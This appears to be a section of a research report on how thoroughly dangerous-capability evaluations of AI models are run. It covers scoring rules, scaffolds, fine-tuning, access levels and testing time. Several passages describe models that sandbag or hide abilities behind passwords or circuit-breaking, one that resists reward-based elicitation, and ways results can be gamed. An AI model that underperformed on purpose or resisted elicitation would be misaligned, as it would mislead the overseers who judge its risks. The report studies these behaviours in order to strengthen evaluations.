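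An evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can draw different conclusions from the same runs. GPT-6 Astra's score on SRE-Bench is 99% if one success in four runs is enough, 88% if every run counts equally, and 73% if all four runs must succeed. A company with a danger threshold of 75% could stay below it by choosing the last rule.

The definition of success within one run matters just as much. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 126 tasks that involved analysing patient data. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the scaffold Codex, finished and submitted 86.4% of tasks, got the right final answer on 54.0%, and passed every check on its answer and working files on 29.4%. Strict checks make sense for medical research, but in a weapons test they could fail a run for leaving out a required table even though it gave an attacker everything needed.

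### When fewer runs make a better test

Running every task a fixed number of times wastes compute on tasks whose success rate is already clear. AISI designed optstop, the stopping tool described earlier, to avoid this. After each batch of runs, it calculates a range that should contain the true success rate with 97% probability. It stops when the range is narrower than the evaluator's chosen width, for example 5 percentage points, or when more runs barely narrow it. It applies these rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks.

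Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, completing all the runs and noting where the tool would have stopped. The scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. For pass-or-fail tasks, the tool would have cut the number of runs by 59% to 84%. Arviv (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, reports a similar reduction of 80% from another adaptive method, on a benchmark for models that handle images.

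These results are weak evidence about very rare successes, which matter most for a negative result, because the lowest success rate in Pilditch's main test was about 5%. For success rates below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so a 5-point limit becomes a 1-point limit. By a simple calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed to meet the limit from about 70 to about 350. The main test never triggered this safeguard, though Pilditch checked it separately. He also warns that the calculated ranges may be too narrow near 0%. In one simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

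The chosen width of the range should depend on how many tries an attacker could make. A range from 0% to 5% may be precise enough to compare two models, but it includes a success rate of 2%, at which someone with 100 tries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

An evaluator can try optstop without losing data. AISI suggests applying it first to a finished test, then having it report where it would have stopped a new test, and only then letting it stop runs. Tasks must be in random order, or the early results may reflect only the easy ones. Inspect, AISI's testing software, does not shuffle tasks by default, so a reviewer should check this setting.

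Runs saved on tasks the model solves reliably are most useful on the tasks it has failed. Suppose an evaluator plans 20 runs at each of 50 tasks, 1,000 in total, and the model solves 40 of the tasks in all of its first five runs. The evaluator could stop testing those 40 after 200 runs and give the other ten tasks 50 runs each. The total would fall to 700, and if the model never solved those ten, the upper bound on its success rate at each would be 6% instead of 14%.

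## Tools, scaffolds and prompts

A thousand runs will all fail if the task needs a web browser and the model doesn't have one. A reviewer therefore needs to know which tools, scaffold and prompts the model had, and how the evaluator arrived at that set-up.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) describe this work in detail. They assume the team has a set of practice tasks, on which it can try anything, and a separate set of test tasks, which it saves for the end. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. AISI's 2025 protocol follows much the same logic.

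### From the baseline to the final test

1. The team sets up a baseline. METR's minimum is a model that can reason before it acts, run commands and see their output, and keep going when a task outgrows the text it can read at once. A team with several scaffolds should try them all, or explain why it expects its choice to do best. This step leaves behind the baseline's code and a first score.
2. The team runs the model on the practice tasks, after the pilot study that AISI's protocol calls for. It now has transcripts and a dated score.
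3. It sorts the failures. METR separates spurious failures, such as a crashed tool, from real limits, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept. It puts trade-offs in a group of their own. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could hurt it on other tasks. The team's notes on each failure belong in the record.
4. It changes something and runs the practice tasks again. Under METR's rule, the team can stop when it has dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types. It can also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes of failure if new types keep emerging. The repeated rounds produce a version history, a series of scores and a list of ideas that failed.
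5. It removes one component at a time to see which ones matter. In the cyber tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, government testers took away the Python tool or the command line and measured the effect on the success rate.
6. It runs the final test once. METR makes an exception for spurious failures that first appear here, which the team can fix and rerun or count as successes. If the reruns lower the total score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

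METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the EU, recommends using two to five tasks for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It is written for automated question-and-answer tests and formally excludes agent tests, though it says many of its practices are useful there too. Under this split, a team with only 20 hard hacking tasks would have four to six for the final test, which is very few. The team would do better to practise on public tasks of the same kind and save its own for the end.

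The separation matters because a team that tries many versions will pick some that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks with any of them. If the team tries every prompt once, the best one will score about 71% on average, but it will average only 50% on new tasks.

### Why the history is better evidence than the scaffold

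Two teams could submit identical scaffolds, one downloaded that morning and the other developed over three weeks. The downloaded scaffold may work just as well, but only the team that developed its own can show what happened when it tried to improve the scaffold further for the model being tested.

An invented history shows what a reader can learn. The team has 40 practice tasks and runs each five times per version.

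| Day | Change | Success rate | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best public scaffold, unchanged | 24% | Yes |
| 3 | Stopped a tool from cutting off long outputs | 37% | Yes |
| 5 | Second copy of the model reviews each plan | 35% | No |
| 8 | File where the model keeps passwords and addresses | 46% | Yes |
| 11 | Model sees how many tokens it has left | 48% | Yes |
| 13 | Web search | 47% | No |
| 15 | Reworded instructions | 48% | No |

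The last three changes together gained two points, so another week of similar work would probably not have gained much. The scaffold was almost as good on day 8, but the latest change had just added nine points, and nobody could have known then that the gains were about to end. A negative result from day 8 would therefore deserve less trust than one from day 15.

Flat scores can also mean that the team ran out of good ideas, so the record should list the ideas that failed. A reader can then spot what the team didn't try, such as giving the model a way to keep notes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including settings they discarded.

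The scores need to come from enough runs to distinguish an improvement from chance variation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of the same 15 on a second run with identical settings. A team with so few runs could easily record that difference as an improvement.

A record needs to include a scaffold's history, not only its name. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three entries on a public leaderboard with the same scaffold name and model. The entries were submitted on different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 software tasks.

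### How much the scaffold changes the score

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each question.

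On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap.

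Other comparisons found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded.

That percentage makes scaffolds seem less important than they are. By the same measure, the choice of model explained only 2.7% of the variation, because most of it came from differences between tasks and from chance. The models also solved 84–98% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could improve little. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another.

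METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

Liu and colleagues looked at every model that appeared on the leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds had a median of 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points. These entries came from different teams at different times, so some of the difference reflects the teams' skill and effort.

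*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes older hacking tests in which GPT-4o answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about hacking contests but solved only 19.5% of the practical tasks. With a tool that retrieved relevant reference material, GPT-4o solved 36.5% of them.

The measured effects therefore range from under one point to nearly 30, and an evaluator can't know beforehand where a new model will fall. AISI's figure of five to twenty times more training compute comes from a 2023 estimate and is no guide to a 2026 model. The small effects mostly come from tests that the models nearly always pass, but a negative result usually comes from a test that the model mostly fails, where a better scaffold has more room to help.

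### When one AI model builds the scaffold for another

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) had AI models develop scaffolds. Each "builder" model received 195 practice questions with answers and wrote a scaffold for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The builder tried the scaffold on the practice questions, studied the errors and revised the scaffold. A person then ran the finished version on the full set of 3,900 questions, which tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could keep track of what people in a story believe and want.

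GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to an average of 76.3% and to 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 built.

Final scores correlated strongly with the best practice score (0.96) but only weakly with the number of practice rounds (0.17). Builders had an incentive to use few rounds and averaged about five, so the study can't show what 50 rounds would do. It still gives reviewers a reason to look at how the scores changed and to ignore how many revisions a team lists.

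Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. In one run, code or fixed rules answered essentially every question, so the 88% score measured the builder's ability instead of the weaker model's. The same could happen in a dangerous capability test if a strong model writes an attack program into the scaffold. The result would still matter, because an attacker might use both models, but it wouldn't show that the tested model could carry out the attack. The record should state which steps the scaffold's own code or another model performed.

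Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below its own baseline in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test when it used the builders' scaffolds. Evaluators should always include the plain baseline in the comparison.

### Errors, tricks and how to check for them

The scaffold used in a test may suit a different model better than the one being tested. Liu and colleagues found pairs of scaffolds in which one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds and found agreement ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would be perfect. A team that reuses last year's scaffold may have put excellent work into fitting it to last year's model rather than the current one. The reviewer should look for practice scores from the model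 under test with at least two scaffolds.

A tool on the list may not work. Two of the three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues used would not install on some of the task computers until the team made repairs. The same two scaffolds pointed the models to a different version of a program from the one the grader used, and 13 runs were lost as a result. Models may also not use a tool that works. METR describes models that fetch web pages from the command line even though they have a browser.

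For each tool, the record should give the number of calls, the share that succeeded and the number of runs in which the model used it. If 3,900 of 4,000 browser calls returned errors, the model effectively had no browser. Some faults, such as a search that always returns nothing, produce no error, so the reviewer should also read a few of the tools' outputs. A high number of calls does not by itself indicate quality. In Starace's study, the two more structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls than the simple loop but recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions.

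Comparing scaffolds task by task helps find hidden faults. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's own scaffolds. In some, the model's answer was right, but the scoring code rejected it because of a stray space or line break.

A scaffold's development history has become easy to fake. An AI model can write 30 plausible versions in an afternoon, with comments and failed experiments, and version-control software accepts whatever dates the user enters. The practice runs are harder to fake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to store the exact code version with each log and to label the log as a debugging, practice or final run. A reviewer can then pick an old version and ask for its transcripts.

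The reviewer can also rerun the versions before and after a large recorded gain. In the invented history above, the jump from 24% to 37% should reappear to within a few points if the same model is still available. This check takes 400 runs, so it's practical for one or two jumps but not for the whole history.

Tuning on the test tasks inflates the final score. It can also make weak elicitation look strong, because the history shows steady gains that came from hints about particular tasks. This can happen by accident. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one benchmark's official scaffold included worked examples that overlapped with its test tasks.

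A reviewer can search the prompts and code for names, file paths and answers from the test tasks. METR also treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign. But the test tasks may be harder, so the evaluator should also run the original baseline on them once development is over. If the new scaffold beats the baseline by 24 points on the practice tasks but only 2 on the test tasks, most of the improvement didn't carry over.

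### What counts as enough

Nobody can prove that a better scaffold doesn't exist. METR asks the team to declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally has another team try to improve it. The declaration takes no effort to make, but using a second team is expensive.

The evaluator's scaffold should do at least as well on the practice tasks as the best scaffold publicly available on the date of the test. Outsiders can check this minimum because they can find out what was public on that date and, if they have the tasks and access to the model, rerun the comparison. The best scaffold differs between models, so the evaluator should try two or three and record their versions. The scaffolds needn't be elaborate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that a simple scaffold with well-chosen tools can do nearly as well as a full-featured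 one.

Developers themselves exceed this minimum, with reported scores 2–4% above the best open-source results for models of the same generation, according to the same survey. The difference can be larger when the public scaffold is a standard one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A developer that tests its own model should therefore have to match its own product as well as the public scaffolds.

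Evaluators should also let an AI model try to improve the scaffold. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini raised its own score by 17 to 22 points this way, and stronger models improving the scaffold raised it by about 27 to 31. The gains may be smaller in hacking or biology, but attackers can use the same method. A few practice rounds also take few resources compared with weeks of an engineer's time.

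Public scaffolds improve from month to month, so a test that met the minimum in March may fall short by June. UK AISI counts the release of new agent frameworks among its reasons to retest a model. An evaluator who has kept the practice tasks can run those in the new scaffold first, and repeat the full test only if the model does clearly better.

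## Fine-tuning and access to versions without safeguards

Prompts, tools and scaffolds don't change the model, but an evaluator can also test a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune the model on the kind of task in the test. Either can bring out an ability that no prompt has. If the model is closed, meaning it stays on the developer's servers, an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to do either.

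### What prompts can miss

A prompt reveals an ability only if the model does its best. The model may instead refuse, sandbag, or adjust its answers to the person who seems to be asking. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who has tried 50 prompts without success can't tell whether the next one would have worked.

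Refusals can hide an ability completely. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. After further training, which included teaching it not to refuse, the model scored higher than the experts.

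Training a model not to refuse can also damage it. In a UK AISI exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a group of models this way. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the abilities that another team had hidden in two of the models did not appear, and scores on most tasks got significantly worse. OpenAI had more success with gpt-oss, whose non-refusing version kept its score on GPQA, a general science test. A record should therefore show how often the model still refused after this training, and how it compared with the released version on a general test.

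### Experiments with hidden abilities

Fine-tuning on the task itself is usually a stronger elicitation method. Researchers study it by hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it. Because they know the ability is there, they can tell when a method has missed it.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the standard way of hiding a model's ability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The main tasks were coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code. They tried to recover the full performance without the password by training the models on correct demonstrations or by rewarding their good answers.

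On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations did not work as well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its real ability.

Training the locked model with rewards but no demonstrations recovered most of its ability in coding and fault-finding. This worked much less well in mathematics, because the model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

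*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) added a harder case called circuit-breaking, which is extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. The study compared prompting, fine-tuning and "steering", which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study but steering failed, and that only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks.

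Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 password-locked models of their own. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores. A more precise form of steering did about as well, but it needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which an evaluator may not have. On a circuit-broken model they built, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the model still performed almost normally with the password.

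A second follow-up, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), got quite different results. It tested four models built with the methods of *The Elicitation Game*, comparing five worked examples in the prompt with five runs of fine-tuning the whole model.

| How the ability was hidden | Accuracy with five examples in the prompt | Average accuracy after fine-tuning | Spread between training runs |
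|---|---|---|---|
| Password, base model | 58% | 28% | ±17 points |
| Password, chat model | 51% | 18% | ±4 points |
| Circuit-breaking, base model | 27% | 58% | ±2 points |
| Circuit-breaking, chat model | 28% | 29% | ±11 points |

Here prompting worked better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models, and fine-tuning was clearly better on only one of the others. The two follow-ups used different models, examples and training settings, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement has learned little. The record should include the scores from several training runs, the spread between them, and the best score from prompting alone.

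### A fine-tuning test that missed

The AISI exercise shows that fine-tuning can miss an ability even when the evaluators work hard. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. Both were made from Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in the 2024 study. The evaluators spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

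They then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct solution exposed the model they had missed, which underperformed on many kinds of task. The other model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and judged it harmless. They had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. Taylor and colleagues later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

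If this had been a real test, the evaluators could truthfully have reported that they fine-tuned the model and its hacking did not improve. Only a record of what they trained it on would have revealed the problem.

### Why planted cases may be too easy

Researchers usually hide an ability by teaching the model a simple rule about a password, which further training may easily undo. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned the rule from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. A frontier model might underperform for more complicated reasons. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about being tested could also adapt to resist elicitation. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reward-based elicitation, although fine-tuning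 on examples quickly restored their abilities.

Good demonstrations are also harder to get for the tasks that matter most. A correct answer to a coding exercise takes minutes, but a complete attack on a large network might take an expert weeks. If the model is better than the available experts, nobody can write a demonstration that shows its full ability. Training on another model's solutions may not help, because it can disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to work through problems.

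These experiments are therefore better at exposing weak effort than at proving that an ability is absent. One demonstration was often enough to recover a hidden skill, so an evaluator with fine-tuning access needs a good reason for not training on any demonstrations. But this result from a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show that fine-tuning has brought out everything a frontier model can do.

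### OpenAI's worst-case test

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't stop others from fine-tuning it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reward-based training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking.

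The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests, but it was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where its score rose by less than the margin of error. It also failed every attempt at five practice networks unless it had hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches.

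OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work. The group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI would expect a model to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

This is fairly strong evidence of effort, because few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's, and the company also tried several alternatives, none of which raised hacking scores by more than four points. Wallace and colleagues admit they may still have fallen short. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The budget they describe is the one they assume an attacker would have,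 and a full effort record would also need to state what OpenAI itself spent.

The result provides little evidence about newer models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. If a developer reports only how often its open-weight model refuses harmful requests, readers have almost no evidence about what the model could do after someone removes the refusals.

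### What to record

For a test that includes fine-tuning, the record should give:

- the exact version of the model, and how it differs from the released one
- who did the training, including who made any helpful-only version
- the number of training examples, where they came from, and how closely they match the test tasks
- the compute used, and every training run, including failed ones
- the learning curve, meaning the test score at regular points during training
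- how the evaluator chose which point in training to report
- scores before and after training, on both the dangerous task and a general test

The choice of which point in training to test matters because scores go up and down during training. OpenAI used a separate set of hacking challenges to decide when to stop, and tested on others. The AISI team picked the point with the highest score on the test itself, which is a reasonable way to look for a hidden ability but somewhat inflates the final score.

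The learning curve and the two pairs of scores are most useful together, as some invented results show.

| Dangerous task | General test | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 12% to 34%, still climbing | Stays at 70% | The evaluator stopped too early, and 34% is a lower bound |
| Stays at 12% | Stays at 70% | The model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too weak |
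| Falls from 12% to 10% | Falls from 70% to 52% | The training damaged the model, so the result shows very little |
| Stays at 12%, but easier tasks of the same kind rise by 20 points | Stays at 70% | The training worked, so this is the best evidence that the model lacks the ability |

The general test should require written answers. Le and colleagues applied their steering method to a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* and recovered 35% of the hidden performance when they counted only coherent answers. The method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but much of the text the model wrote was incoherent.

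### Fine-tuning for show

A developer that wants a negative result can fine-tune a model in a way that is unlikely to reveal a dangerous capability, most easily by using too little data. Ten examples might be plenty for a coding task but far too few for multiple-choice questions, so a reviewer needs to know the task to judge the number. If the score is still rising when the examples run out, the evaluator should have used more.

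Unsuitable data is harder to notice, because the developer can report thousands of examples and a large compute bill. The examples might cover general programming when the test is about hacking, as happened by accident with Oak. Or they might cover the right subject but be of poor quality. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Reviewers should ask to see a random sample of the training examples and have an expert grade them.

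A developer can also train so aggressively that the model gets worse at everything. The score on the dangerous task then falls, and the developer can truthfully report that fine-tuning did not increase the danger. An evaluator can detect this by running a test of general capabilities on the same fine-tuned version.

An evaluator could easily make up a learning curve, but faking a fine-tuned model is much harder. If the evaluator keeps the fine-tuned weights, an outsider with access can rerun both tests on them. Even a cryptographic proof that the training took place would not show that the data was suitable. To test the whole procedure, an evaluator can plant an ability in a copy of the model and check whether the same training recovers it.

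### What the evaluator was not allowed to do

If a developer's own team didn't fine-tune its model, that was the company's choice, but an outside evaluator may not have had the access to do it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that make this difference easier to see. Each level includes everything in the one before.

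| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information and time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it text, use a helpful-only version, read its reasoning and turn off filters | Basic facts about training, safeguards and internal tests, and at least 20 business days |
| 2 | Fine-tune it on any data, change how it selects words and see the probability of each word | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, and at least 20 business days |
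| 3 | Inspect and change its internal activity, and set its own goal for the training | Details of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days |

An evaluator with level 1 access may have been unable to fine-tune the model, but it made a poor choice if it tested only the refusing version. An evaluator with level 2 access that didn't fine-tune needs to explain why. Lack of time can be a good explanation. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

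Developers can combine access from different levels, for example by allowing fine-tuning but giving very little information, so a level number alone doesn't show what access the evaluator had. The record should list each kind of access the evaluator asked for, the date of the request and the developer's answer, so that readers can tell whether the developer refused fine-tuning or the evaluator never asked for it.

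An evaluator isn't to blame when the developer refuses access, but the negative result is still weaker evidence. In the earlier calculation, a diligent evaluator's negative result left a 4.1% chance that the model had the capability. If a ban on fine-tuning cuts the chance of finding the capability from 90% to 60%, that 4.1% rises to 14.6%, however hard the evaluator works. A developer can therefore benefit from refusing access and then citing the outside evaluator's negative result. The summary of the results should mention the refusal, so that readers don't have to find it in an appendix.

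Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide level 2 access without serious security risks, for example by letting evaluators fine-tune through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried level 3 methods on a closed model.

### Does fine-tuning overstate the risk of a closed model?

Developers can object that users of a closed model can't retrain it, so a test that retrains it measures a danger that doesn't exist. This objection has some merit. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if some reasonable prompt can bring it out, and acknowledge that fine-tuning can also add new abilities. In the AISI exercise, Oak's score rose by about 35 points after one demonstration but by only 13 with the password, so most of the gain did not come from hidden ability. Some of the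 models that hid nothing also improved by 10 points.

But customers can fine-tune some closed models. They could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, through Microsoft's cloud service. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable in such cases. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can also train it freely, so a developer that relies on a negative result to justify weak security needs a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

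Even if nobody outside the company trains the model, a small amount of fine-tuning can substitute for prompts that users might think of but the evaluator didn't. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a model to hack, so if the model's score jumps afterwards, it probably had much of the skill already. If the score jumps after 10,000 demonstrations, the training itself is a more likely explanation.

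An evaluator can get some idea of how much a model learned from fine-tuning by training a weaker model on the same examples. If both improve by 10 points, the examples may have taught both models the task. If only the model under test improves, and by 30 points, there may well be a prompt that achieves the same gain. For a closed model, the report should give the best score without fine-tuning, the score after a few demonstrations and, if the weights might leak, the score after as much training as a thief could afford.

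## Time on task and the skill of the testers

Writing a scaffold, reading failed runs and preparing training examples all take people's time, so evaluators often cite the length of a test as proof of effort. But "two weeks of testing" can mean very different amounts of work.

Suppose an evaluator has access to a model for ten business days. One tester working half-time puts in 40 hours, and four working full-time put in 320. If the four have 80 tasks to cover, they have four hours for each task, or less than one hour if they lose 250 hours to broken servers.

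A record should therefore give calendar days of access, person-hours worked and hours per task separately. Calendar days limit what the evaluator could do, such as rerunning a test after finding a bug. They are easy to confirm because the developer and the evaluator both know the dates. Person-hours measure how much human attention the test received, but often only the evaluator can vouch for them. Hours per task, especially on tasks the model failed, are the most closely related to the chance of finding a capability, but evaluators seldom publish them.

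In June 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models, running each one eight times on each of 131 tasks. That made 1,048 runs per model, but METR spent only about one workday per model on elicitation, or less than four minutes per task in an eight-hour day. METR listed the short time as a limitation. A reader who saw only the number of runs would have thought the elicitation much more thorough.

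Dates can also show how much of an access period was useful. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, METR learned that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. It collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November.

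The earlier days were still useful because METR found seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an early version. Excluding those tasks raised its estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Some reports describe access in detail but omit how much time the testers had. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. It gives no dates or hours, so a reader can't tell whether the team had enough time to use these resources well.

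### How long outside testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to the newspaper, testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests.

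Published access periods since then have mostly been short too. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected many of them from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is useful for finding the original documents but can't replace them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds a more recent case. The last column below converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

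| Model | Outside evaluator | Reported period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | about 10 |
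| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The range for o3 reflects two accounts of the same work. OpenAI reported that the work spanned 15 days, while METR described it as three weeks. Both would be right if OpenAI was counting business days. A record can avoid this ambiguity by giving the start and end dates.

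The table includes only cases with a published length, and miclchen warns that these may not be typical. It also leaves out evaluators who got no access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

None of these periods reaches the EU Code's 20 business days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but its evaluation took three weeks. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, since the earliest cases predate the Code, the Code gives 20 days only as an example, and the developers' own teams may have had longer.

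Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. But a longer period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the tested version no longer matches the released one. They also assume that staffing stays the same, so that more days mean more expert hours, and a record has to show whether staffing did stay the same.

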